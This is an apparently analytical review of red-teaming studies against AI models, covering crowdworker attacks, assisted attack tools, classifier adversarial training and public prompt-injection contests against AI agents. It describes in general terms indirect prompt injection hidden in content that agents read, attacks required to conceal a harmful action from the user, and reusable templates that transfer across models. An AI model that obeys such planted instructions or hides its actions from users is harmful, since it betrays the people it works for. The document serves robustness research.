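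This makes a training set of only hits seem poor value. At the study's rates of pay and a hit rate of 27%, one hit against BERT costs about $0.70 in wages, which covers $0.55 for the 3.7 questions it takes on average, plus the bonus. An ordinary question costs $0.15. A set of only hits therefore costs nearly five times as much per example, and it leaves out the misses, which were useful for training.

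Wallace and colleagues reply that studies like this one stop too early. They argue that a single round mostly collects the weaknesses of one model, while many rounds against an improving model should together cover much more of the task. Their results fit this. For the first four rounds, or about 2,200 examples, models trained on ordinary data did better. By the end, models trained on examples from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data, measured on an expert-made test set. The adversarial examples were also more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, and contained fewer cues that would let a model guess the label.

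The two results are compatible. Kaushik and colleagues spread their questions over thousands of passages and tested on material from elsewhere, where Wallace and colleagues found no gain either. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since Kaushik and colleagues' smaller training sets held 11,300 questions, about as many as each group wrote over the 20 rounds. Many rounds of adversarial data can make a model considerably better on the material that people attacked, but neither study gives much reason to expect the benefit to spread far beyond it.

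Wallace and colleagues' adversarial examples cost about twice as much as their ordinary ones, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on 22,000 ordinary examples. Doubling the ordinary data would have to cut errors by 26% to match the adversarial result. That seems unlikely because each paragraph already had about 1,100 statements, so the extra cost was probably justified for a long project on a narrow subject. A project that could afford only a few rounds would have done better with ordinary data.

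*Beat the AI* suggests two ways to get more out of the money. One is to write questions against a weaker model, such as BiDAF. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the questions that workers had written to beat it. It scored 39.9 after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Questions that beat BiDAF were easier to get, and training on them lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions less, from 82.8 to 80.0, compared with 72.1 after training on the questions written against RoBERTa. The other way is to mix adversarial and ordinary questions. When Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, the loss on ordinary questions disappeared. Mixing also helped in Kaushik and colleagues' study, though ordinary data still gave better results on several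 of the outside datasets.

Writing a successful adversarial example probably takes more effort now than it did in these studies. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024), a paper on writing adversarial questions, reports that large language models attract more people who want to test their limits but are also much harder to defeat. Some researchers now get their adversarial training data from automated attackers. In the competition described in *Adversarial Arena*, ten university teams built bots that either attacked or defended a model on cybersecurity tasks, and the bots' matches produced 19,683 conversations. Training an open model on these conversations improved its score for writing secure code by 18%, and its score on a separate test of whether models go along with requests to help with cyberattacks by 29%.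 People still had to build the attackers, but once an attacker exists, producing another thousand examples takes only computing time.

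## Crowdworkers against chat assistants of different sizes

The models in these studies each did one narrow task with right and wrong answers, but there is no answer key for whether a chat assistant's reply is harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early red-teaming test of chat assistants, run by the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers attacked assistants of three sizes, each built in four ways, which helps separate the effect of size from that of safety training.

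### The workers and their task

All 324 workers lived in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, and asked them to talk with an assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They got a short list of possible topics but no definition of harm, and they did not know which model they were talking to.

At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to get a harmful reply, and Anthropic a record of which replies people considered worse. Each conversation counted as one attack, and most lasted one to four turns. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

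Between November 2021 and June 2022, the workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. They earned at least $60,000, or roughly $1.54 per attack and $4.40 per self-reported success. Workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so each success took about 17 minutes or less on average.

### Four kinds of assistant

The three sizes were 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At each size, Ganguli and colleagues built four assistants:

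- The plain model was a general language model that had seen one example conversation, so that it would answer like an assistant, and had no safety measures.
- The prompted model had seen 14 example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies to each message and showed the worker the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
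- The model trained with human feedback started as a prompted model and then learned, by trial and error, to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

Anthropic trained the scoring model on the workers' choices to predict which of two replies from the largest prompted model a worker would call less harmful. Anthropic also trained it to rate helpfulness, because an assistant can be harmless by refusing everything.

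Rejection sampling can be very effective even though the model itself doesn't change. Suppose half of a prompted model's possible replies to a message are harmful. A worker who sees two of them has a 75% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. If the model writes 16 replies and a perfect scorer picks the two least harmful, the worker sees a harmful one only when at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, which happens about once in 3,900 messages. The method helps much less against a message that draws harmful replies 90% of the time, where the chance falls only from 99% to 51%. Real scorers also make mistakes, which makes the method less effective than these figures suggest.

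### What changed with size

Ganguli and colleagues measured success by the workers' own ratings and by the scoring model's rating of the most harmful reply in each conversation. The table gives the number of attacks on each assistant and the trend in each measure from the smallest size to the largest.

| Kind of assistant | Attacks, 2.7B | Attacks, 13B | Attacks, 52B | Scoring model's verdict | Workers' ratings |
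|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | Flat | No clear trend |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Flat | No clear trend |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Flat | No clear trend |
| Trained with human feedback | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Less harmful with size | No clear trend |

The study's main finding is that only the assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. A plain model with 19 times as many parameters as the small one was about as easy to attack. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, though the largest model trained with human feedback matched them on the scoring model's scores.

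Size alone did not lower the hit rate, but safety measures built from people's attacks did. Giving the prompted model 14 good examples made no discernible difference, although this had been surprisingly effective in Anthropic's earlier tests on fixed sets of prompts. Apparently, people who could choose their own approach got around a safety measure that had worked well against fixed prompts.

The result differs from *Beat the AI*, where stronger reading models were harder to fool even without training on the workers' questions. A plain language model's task is to continue a conversation plausibly, and a harmful reply can be a plausible continuation, so there is less reason to expect that getting better at this task will make it safer. Three sizes of one company's models are a small sample, and later studies compare capability with robustness across many more models.

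The evidence that human feedback works better in larger models is weaker than the headline suggests. The trend appears only in the scores from the scoring model, and Anthropic had trained these assistants to get good scores from that kind of model. The larger assistants may have been better only at getting good scores, or they may have been safer in a way that the workers' ratings were too noisy to reveal. The two measures generally agreed, but conversations that workers rated the same had widely varying scores. Each assistant was also trained against a scoring model of its own size, so the largest assistant had the largest scoring model. The flat trend for plain models is better supported because it appears in both measures.

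The results probably make the last two kinds of assistant look easier to beat than they were. Anthropic could build them only after workers had attacked the prompted model, so workers had probably had more practice by the time they faced them. But the rejection-sampling assistants tended to be harmless by being evasive, so some of what made them robust probably also made them less useful.

### Disagreement, skill and templates

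To check the workers' ratings, three other people rated 1,000 of the conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest model trained with human feedback. Agreement among the four raters, including the original worker, was poor. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

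If raters call 35% of attacks successful, a kappa of 0.49 means two of them agree about 77% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. This much random disagreement tends to make real differences between models look smaller. Some conversations were also beyond the raters' knowledge, since judging whether instructions for making a drug or a weapon would work takes expertise that Anthropic had no reason to think they had.

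The choice of automated judge can decide which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under an automated attack. A human rater counted nearly equal shares of the two models' replies as successful attacks, 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and another at 3.5% and 7.7%. The researchers also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

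About 50 of the workers in Anthropic's study made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed the results with a separate baseline for each worker, and the main patterns held.

Some workers produced many near-identical attacks by changing a word or two in a template. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. The crowdworkers in Adversarial NLI earned a bonus for each verified error, so they had more reason to keep trying against a difficult model. A low hit rate in Anthropic's study may be partly due to workers moving on instead of continuing to try.

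The crowdworkers left some attacks undiscovered. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of attack that worked on the model trained with human feedback but was missing from the crowdworkers' data. No worker asked for harmful computer code either, although the models had been trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues thought more specific instructions might have prompted such attacks, but had wanted to leave room for creativity.

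The wording of instructions seems to matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them in 45 versions. A model then followed each version to attack other models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Because a model stood in for the workers, these results only suggest how people might respond.

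### Violations per hour in Llama 2

Meta counted how many prompts each person found per hour that made a model break its safety rules, a measure that depends less on how people divide their work into attempts. Its report on a family of open models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes red-teaming by more than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. After each exercise, Meta used the results in further safety training and had people attack the new version.

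For the version with 7 billion parameters, the rate fell over several rounds from 1.8 violating prompts per person per hour to 0.45. The average time needed to find one rose fourfold, from about 33 minutes to about 133, although the model did not get any larger. At the final rate, 350 people would still find about 158 violating prompts in an hour.

Meta did not use an unchanged model as a control, so changes in the team could have exaggerated the improvement or hidden some of it. The measure also counts prompts rather than distinct weaknesses, so fixing one weakness that yields, say, twenty similar prompts can lower the figure sharply even if most other weaknesses remain.

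*Llama 2* also reports that when old prompts were replayed, each new version rejected, on average, 90% of those that had succeeded in earlier exercises. The rate at which people found new successful prompts fell by 75% over several rounds, which would be only about 37% per round if there were three rounds with equal percentage cuts. The replay therefore made each repair look much more effective than fresh attacks did. Part of the 90% may not reflect repairs at all, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and some of those prompts might have failed on a second try against the old version.

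Meta's raters agreed with each other far more than Anthropic's had. Three people judged each reply to a separate set of about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and their agreement on the Llama 2 chat models averaged 0.92, measured with a different statistic, Gwet's AC2. Agreement was lower for models that broke the rules more often, since it is easier for people to agree about a model that nearly always refuses.

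### The old attacks and current models

All of these assistants are obsolete, and the attacks written against them no longer challenge newer models much. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark replays attacks from Anthropic's collection on newer models, and two other models score the replies on a scale where 1 is harmless. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists six 2025 models' scores on this test and on HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests.

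| Model | Anthropic's 2022 attacks | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

Models with very different scores on HarmBench get similar scores on the crowdworkers' attacks. When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced *HELM Safety*, they warned that even the best-scoring models were very likely to behave unsafely in some situations.

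Developers still use human attacks to compare new models. OpenAI, for example, found GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests drawn partly from human red-teaming. Public exercises now aim more for breadth. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that a varied public can find harms that a developer's own staff would miss. In a 2026 exercise described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. In one case, extracting the data took 1.09 hours in English but worked immediately in Khmer on the same app.

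## Contractors with and without tools: the injury classifier

The attackers in the earlier studies could see how a model responded, but they had to think of the next attempt themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, gave some of its attackers software that suggested what to change, and measured how long people took with and without it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes the experiment.

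A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new sentence, and the software discarded the sentence if the estimate was above a set threshold. Injury meant anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, including illness and death. The classifier was the target model, so a hit was a passage that it passed as harmless even though someone got hurt. Ziegler and colleagues chose the task as a stand-in for uses of AI where a single failure could be catastrophic, so a good average score was not enough.

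### Three rounds of attacks

The original classifier trained on 166,210 labelled passages. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote passages on a web page that showed the classifier's estimate. They could submit a passage if they thought it was injurious and the estimate was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples, but labellers judged only 46% of them injurious.

In the second round, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, paraphrased the contractors' examples, changing names and details but keeping the events. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier still passed, five to ten for each original. This added 12,514 paraphrases to the training set, of which 21% were injurious. There were more than eight times as many paraphrases as originals, but only about four times as many injurious ones (roughly 2,600, against 690), probably because the classifier was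 more likely to pass a paraphrase that had accidentally dropped the injury.

For the third round, Redwood built an editing tool. Contractors started from an injurious passage and tried to lower its classifier score while keeping the injury. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. It also highlighted the words that affected the score most. Contractors could also type whatever they liked. This round added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

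Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks on its own. It tended to repeat itself and often wrote harmless passages that a classifier wrongly flagged, which were useless as attacks.

### Time per adversarial example

Contractors then attacked the original classifier and the final one, which had been trained on the examples from all three rounds. The table gives the average minutes per adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

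| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) | 35% |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) | 41% |

The tool cut contractors' time by more than a third against both classifiers. But contractors using it against the final classifier still took 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for those working without it against the original, so three rounds of training slowed attackers more than the tool sped them up. The estimate of 44 minutes without the tool against the final classifier is too uncertain to show whether the tool helped more against the harder target. If the true figure was 31 minutes, the tool saved only 16%.

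The benefit was much smaller than Redwood had expected. Before the comparison, one researcher had guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. Redwood had also announced that a hit on the original classifier took 13 minutes and cost about $8 with the tool, roughly a thousand times less than finding one by reading the story generator's ordinary output. A reader pointed out that people without the tool would also do far better than someone reading ordinary output, and Redwood then ran the test that produced the table. At the same hourly cost, a hit on the final classifier would cost about $16 with the tool and $27 without it.

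In a larger test, contractors used the tool against four classifiers, the original and one saved after each round of training. Each day they attacked a randomly chosen classifier without knowing which one it was. The average time they needed to find a successful attack rose with every round. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly ones that training had failed to remove.

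The successful attacks also became milder. A researcher rated the severity of ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst passage against the original classifier implied that a character had only one hand left, while the worst against the final classifier implied that someone's father had died earlier. Ten passages per classifier is a very small sample, but contractors did tend to submit borderline cases, particularly against the harder targets. The 44 and 26 minutes are therefore how long it took to find a fairly weak failure, and a blatant one would probably have taken longer.

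### Failures on ordinary stories

To see whether the training had made ordinary use safer, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new passages that nobody had written to fool the classifier. People labelled 2,447 of them injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. The estimated share of injurious passages among those that got through was about 3 in 100,000 before adversarial training and 2.2 in 100,000 after, and both confidence intervals extended to zero. The test was too small to detect even a large improvement, since we would expect a classifier that failed half as often to miss one passage instead of two.

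Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The software discarded any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%, which also removed roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences. In this task, readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

Redwood's researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not measurably reduced failures on ordinary stories, and it had not eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%.

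They also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise signs of their own attack methods. They had retrained it only once while contractors were using the tool, which let people repeat simple tactics that worked. The instructions had rewarded a low score rather than a severe injury, which helps explain why contractors wrote borderline cases. A follow-up check suggested that the classifier had not learned much from the tool-edited examples. With a cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of these examples as harmless.

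The classifier had 304 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and it sometimes failed because it did not understand that someone was hurt. A larger, more capable model would have avoided many of these failures, but that would not have shown much about how to make a model robust. The researchers did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, because their choices could explain the weak result. But the doubling in attack time supports the conclusion that these contractors' methods had become less effective more than the conclusion that the classifier had become safe.

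### An assistant that proposes questions

Redwood's tool suggested a word at a time, but a year earlier *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) had tested an assistant that wrote whole questions. Crowdworkers did the same reading comprehension task as in *Beat the AI*, writing questions about a passage and highlighting the answers. The target was a version of ELECTRA that had been trained on adversarial questions and was then the best model on Dynabench for this task. Without help, workers fooled it with 1.86% of their questions, counting only successes that other people had confirmed.

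When a worker highlighted an answer, the assistant proposed a question to go with it. The worker could accept the question, edit it, reject it or ask for another. In some settings, the assistant proposed the answer as well. It was a language model trained on earlier human questions, and the researchers tried three ways of ordering its suggestions:

- The most likely came first, according to the assistant's own probabilities, which tended to give well-formed and fairly simple questions.
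- The least certain came first, meaning the questions on which the target model had the least confidence in its answer.
- The hardest came first, meaning the questions that the target model had answered worst when the software tried them out.

Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to 20 settings and collected 2,000 checked questions in each. In every assisted row below, the assistant was trained on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed hit in all rows except the first.

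| Help given | Seconds per question (median) | Verified model error rate | Seconds per verified hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no bonus for fooling the model | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 |
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Questions, most likely first | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 |
| Questions, least certain first | 72.1 | 5.20% | 1,776 |
| Questions, hardest first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Questions and answers, most likely first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
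| Questions and answers, least certain first | 49.9 | 7.80% | 854 |
| Questions and answers, hardest first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

With the best help, the time per hit fell from 81 minutes to 11. The hit rate rose about fivefold, while workers wrote only about 1.4 times as fast, so most of the saving came from better questions. Suggesting harder questions without answers slowed workers down, presumably because the suggestions took more work to understand and repair, but the higher hit rate more than made up for the lost time. An assistant trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions saved workers almost no time and raised the hit rate less, to between 2.25% and 4.66%.

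Results from one of the other settings raise doubts about how much of this success was due to the workers. In that setting, workers received no bonus for fooling the model, and their assistant had never been trained on adversarial questions, but it showed them the hardest suggestions first. They fooled the model with 4.02% of their questions, more than twice the rate of people who were trying to fool it without help. The software had already tested the suggestions on the target model, so a worker who only corrected a promising one was partly editing the output of an automated attack.

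The highest hit rate did not produce the best training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained new models on each set and tested them on questions workers had written to beat BERT. The models scored 34.2 when trained on unaided adversarial questions, 36.2 with the setting with the shortest time per hit, and 40.3 with questions and answers suggested in order of likelihood. On a collection of other question-answering datasets, training on unaided adversarial questions gave a score of 58.8, and all fifteen settings that combined the assistant with a bonus for fooling the model gave lower scores, from 54.5 to 58.4. The assisted questions may have covered a narrower range, although each training set was small.

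### Machine copies of human attacks

Another way to get more from human attackers is to train a model to imitate them. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, used 16,900 human examples from the first round of Adversarial NLI to train a model that wrote new statements of the same kind. They added these statements to a BERT classifier's training data.

The classifier's accuracy on the round 2 test set rose from 32.5%, no better than guessing, to 43.4% with the better of two imitation methods. On round 3, it rose from 29.4% to about 40% with either method. Standard programs, which altered the human examples without learning how people attack, lowered accuracy on round 2 and barely changed it on round 3.

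The imitations did not need to be very accurate to be useful. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 statements from each source and found that only 39% of those from the simpler imitation method had the correct label, compared with 51% of those from a word-swapping program. Training on the imitations still helped far more than training on the program's statements.

The more successful method mostly recombined existing phrases. For example, it combined a statement about a county's population growth with another about a mountain resort to produce a claim that the mountain's population had grown. Such recombinations can teach a classifier to handle variations on known attacks, but they are unlikely to contain a new kind of attack. The method gave gains on both later rounds with about 1,000 human examples, but the gains largely disappeared with 500 or fewer.

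Sinha and colleagues tested the improved classifier only on stored human attacks, so they could not tell whether people writing new attacks would have taken longer to fool it. Redwood did ask people to attack its own classifier, and they could still fool it after it had trained on about 18,900 adversarial examples, roughly a third of them written or edited by people.

### Gains measured in 2025 and 2026

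The best recent measurement comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), in which 71 people looked for failures in AI shopping assistants, both with and without AI help. One program suggested scenarios to try, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. The mean attack success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Because each person worked in both conditions, differences in skill between groups cannot explain the gain.

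People also tried a wider range of attacks when an assistant helped them. But they often accepted the failures it flagged and the reports it drafted with little change. This is a reason for caution, because such an assistant can influence what people count as a failure as well as how many failures they cause.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger group, the 1,674 users of a public site where people practise attacking AI systems. Users who worked by hand eventually solved 47.6% of challenges, those who combined manual work with automation solved 63.1%, and those who only used automation solved 76.9%. These rates count a challenge as solved however many attempts it took.

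These users chose their own methods, so the differences may reflect skill or persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones, which could account for much of the gap. Some people may have turned to software only after failing by hand, which would make the combined approach look worse than it is. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from log patterns who was using automation. The models on the site are now long out of date.

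In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 professional red-teamers tried a tool that rewrote prompts from the point of view of a character they had described. They found its suggestions useful mainly as a source of ideas, and several went on to try approaches it had not proposed. Those who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more characters had fewer. But more edits also meant more tries, so the editing may not have improved the attacks. The study does not reliably measure how much the tool helped, because everyone worked by hand first and could have improved with practice.

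### How suggestions can narrow an attack

Park and colleagues found that an assistant can introduce people to attacks they would not have thought of, but can also keep them working on variations of its suggestions. The ranking in Redwood's tool favoured words that immediately lowered the score, which suits small changes to a passage that already nearly works. The blatant failure that Redwood later found took several passes of replacing many of the words, and contractors had little reason to go that far when they could submit a borderline example sooner.

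The danger is greater if the model behind the assistant is good at only some kinds of attack. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Meta's Llama 3.3 at fooling a lie-detection classifier. The attacker rewrote a true story so that the classifier would label it deceptive, or a false story so that it would label it truthful. Each attacker had up to ten tries per story and saw the classifier's label after every try.

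People succeeded on 52.2% of the true stories and 52.7% of the false ones. Llama succeeded on 4.2% of the true stories and 90.6% of the false ones. Across all the stories, people succeeded about 52% of the time and Llama about 54%. A person who relied on Llama's suggestions would probably do very well at disguising lies, but might wrongly conclude that the classifier almost never labels a true story as a lie. Unaided people could make it do so about half the time.

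## Public prompt-injection competitions, 2025 and 2026

In the studies so far, researchers chose the attackers and usually paid them for their time. An open contest lets almost anyone try and pays only the winners. HackAPrompt, an early large contest for prompt injection, ran in 2023. About 2,800 people sent more than 600,000 prompts to three language models, all now obsolete. About 8% of the prompts people tried in the practice area worked, compared with about 83% of those they submitted to the contest.

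The later contests described here ran on the Arena, a website owned by the security company Gray Swan. AI developers and government institutes sponsor them, partly to collect the attacks. CAISI values such contests because participants adapt to the model they are attacking.

### How a contest runs

The organisers write scenarios in which an AI agent has simulated tools and a job, such as sorting someone's email. In each scenario, participants must get the agent to take a specific harmful action. They attack directly, by talking to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in something the agent reads.

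Participants choose a scenario and a model, write an attack, see the agent's response immediately and can try again. The Arena hides the models' real names, so nobody can pick a target by its reputation. Software judges the results, and prizes go to people near the top of several leaderboards.

### The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge

The largest contest of 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. AI systems judged each entry first, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals.

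Gray Swan (2025) published the count for every model, seven of them under code names. The success rate per attack attempt was 3.5% overall, ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. On average, people needed about 68 attempts per success against the hardest model and 15 against the easiest. Developers have since replaced both models.

Despite these low rates, participants repeatedly broke every model in all 44 scenarios. Five people tied at the top of the leaderboard with 924 distinct successes each and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken every combination of model and scenario. Their success rate per target was close to 100%, compared with a rate per attempt of 3.5% across the whole contest.

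Zou and colleagues also give an average success rate of 12.7%. This must be measured differently from the success rate per attempt, because no model's rate per attempt was above 6.49%. By the same measure as the 12.7% average, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. A contest with more indirect scenarios would therefore produce a higher average rate against the same models.

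After the contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. Those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which no participant had attacked. The replays probably worked so well because the attacks were only weeks or months old and came from people competing to beat similar models.

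### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large prompt-injection contest, in late 2025, used only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The results cover 37 of the contest's 41 scenarios; the other four were a pilot. OpenAI later reused Arena scenarios to test GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

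An attack had to make the agent take the harmful action, and it usually had to leave no sign of this in the agent's reply to its user. A program checked the agent's tool calls for the action. A model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack passed if every score was high enough.

Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Even the higher rate is lower than one might expect, since participants had seen the agent's response before submitting. Many may have submitted doubtful cases because there was no penalty for failure.

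Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Anthropic, whose models performed best, proposed the contest and advised on its design, but participants did not know which models were Anthropic's.

Much of the difference between Opus 4.5's 0.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.47% in the spring comes from the need to hide the attack, which the spring contest did not generally require, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's best model became three times harder to break. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the other criteria only 23.7% of the time, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. The same calculation gives about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even these adjusted figures are not fairly comparable with the spring results,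 because the spring contest included direct attacks, which succeed less often.

The counts of broken scenarios are also hard to compare, because the models faced different numbers of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning faced about 2,500 attempts per scenario in the spring, while Opus 4.5 faced about 320. With eight times as many attempts, people might have broken Opus 4.5 in many more than 13 scenarios.

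Several conditions also differed from ordinary use. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally protect a model, and most of the models ran without reasoning. The rates therefore describe how well the models resisted on their own, rather than how often an attack on a finished product would work.

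### Why successes kept pace with attempts

Against every model, successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, emphasises that more effort always produced more successes.

Participants could have kept succeeding at a steady rate by reusing a few good ideas rather than finding new weaknesses. Gray Swan removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so an attack that succeeded again with a few words changed counted as another success. One template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with hardly any changes. For some models, the success rate rose after several thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found an idea worth reusing. A developer who blocked those few ideas might prevent a large share of the successful attacks.

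The top 50 participants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of the successes, an average of some 150 each. The other 414 averaged between two and three. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the attempts. If these were the same people, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's, and they succeeded more often mainly because they made far more attempts. They may still have been more skilled, since they could have spent their extra attempts on harder targets.

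Chance also affected the results. Gray Swan judged each attack once, and many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model.

They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Replaying attacks collected against weak models therefore gives almost no information about how robust a strong model is, and a low success rate is reassuring only if the attacks once beat a comparably robust model.

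### Whether rates fell in 2026

Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. The clearest public result from 2026 is for Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November and appears in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. The tracker lists rates for 24 models beside totals that seem to belong to the same contest. The table compares these figures with those from the two 2025 contests. The attempts per person and the overall rates for 2025 come from dividing the published totals.

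| Contest | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Success per attempt, all models | Hardest model | Easiest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | 3.5% | 1.47% | 6.49% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | about 1,260 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 11.4% |

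The overall rate barely moved in twenty months, although almost all the models changed. The gap between models widened. In spring 2025 the easiest model was about four times as easy to break as the hardest, and by November 2026 the ratio was 38. The hardest target in Hazard Hunt was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With a gap this wide, the average depends mostly on which models the organisers included and how many attempts each one received.

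Even the fall from 1.47% to 0.3% for the hardest model to attack is weaker evidence than it looks. The contests used different scenarios and rules for success, and Hazard Hunt may have covered more than prompt injection. Attempts also seem to be counted differently. The spring 2025 figures count whole chats, some of them several messages long, while the tracker counts each user message, which gives a lower rate for the same attacks.

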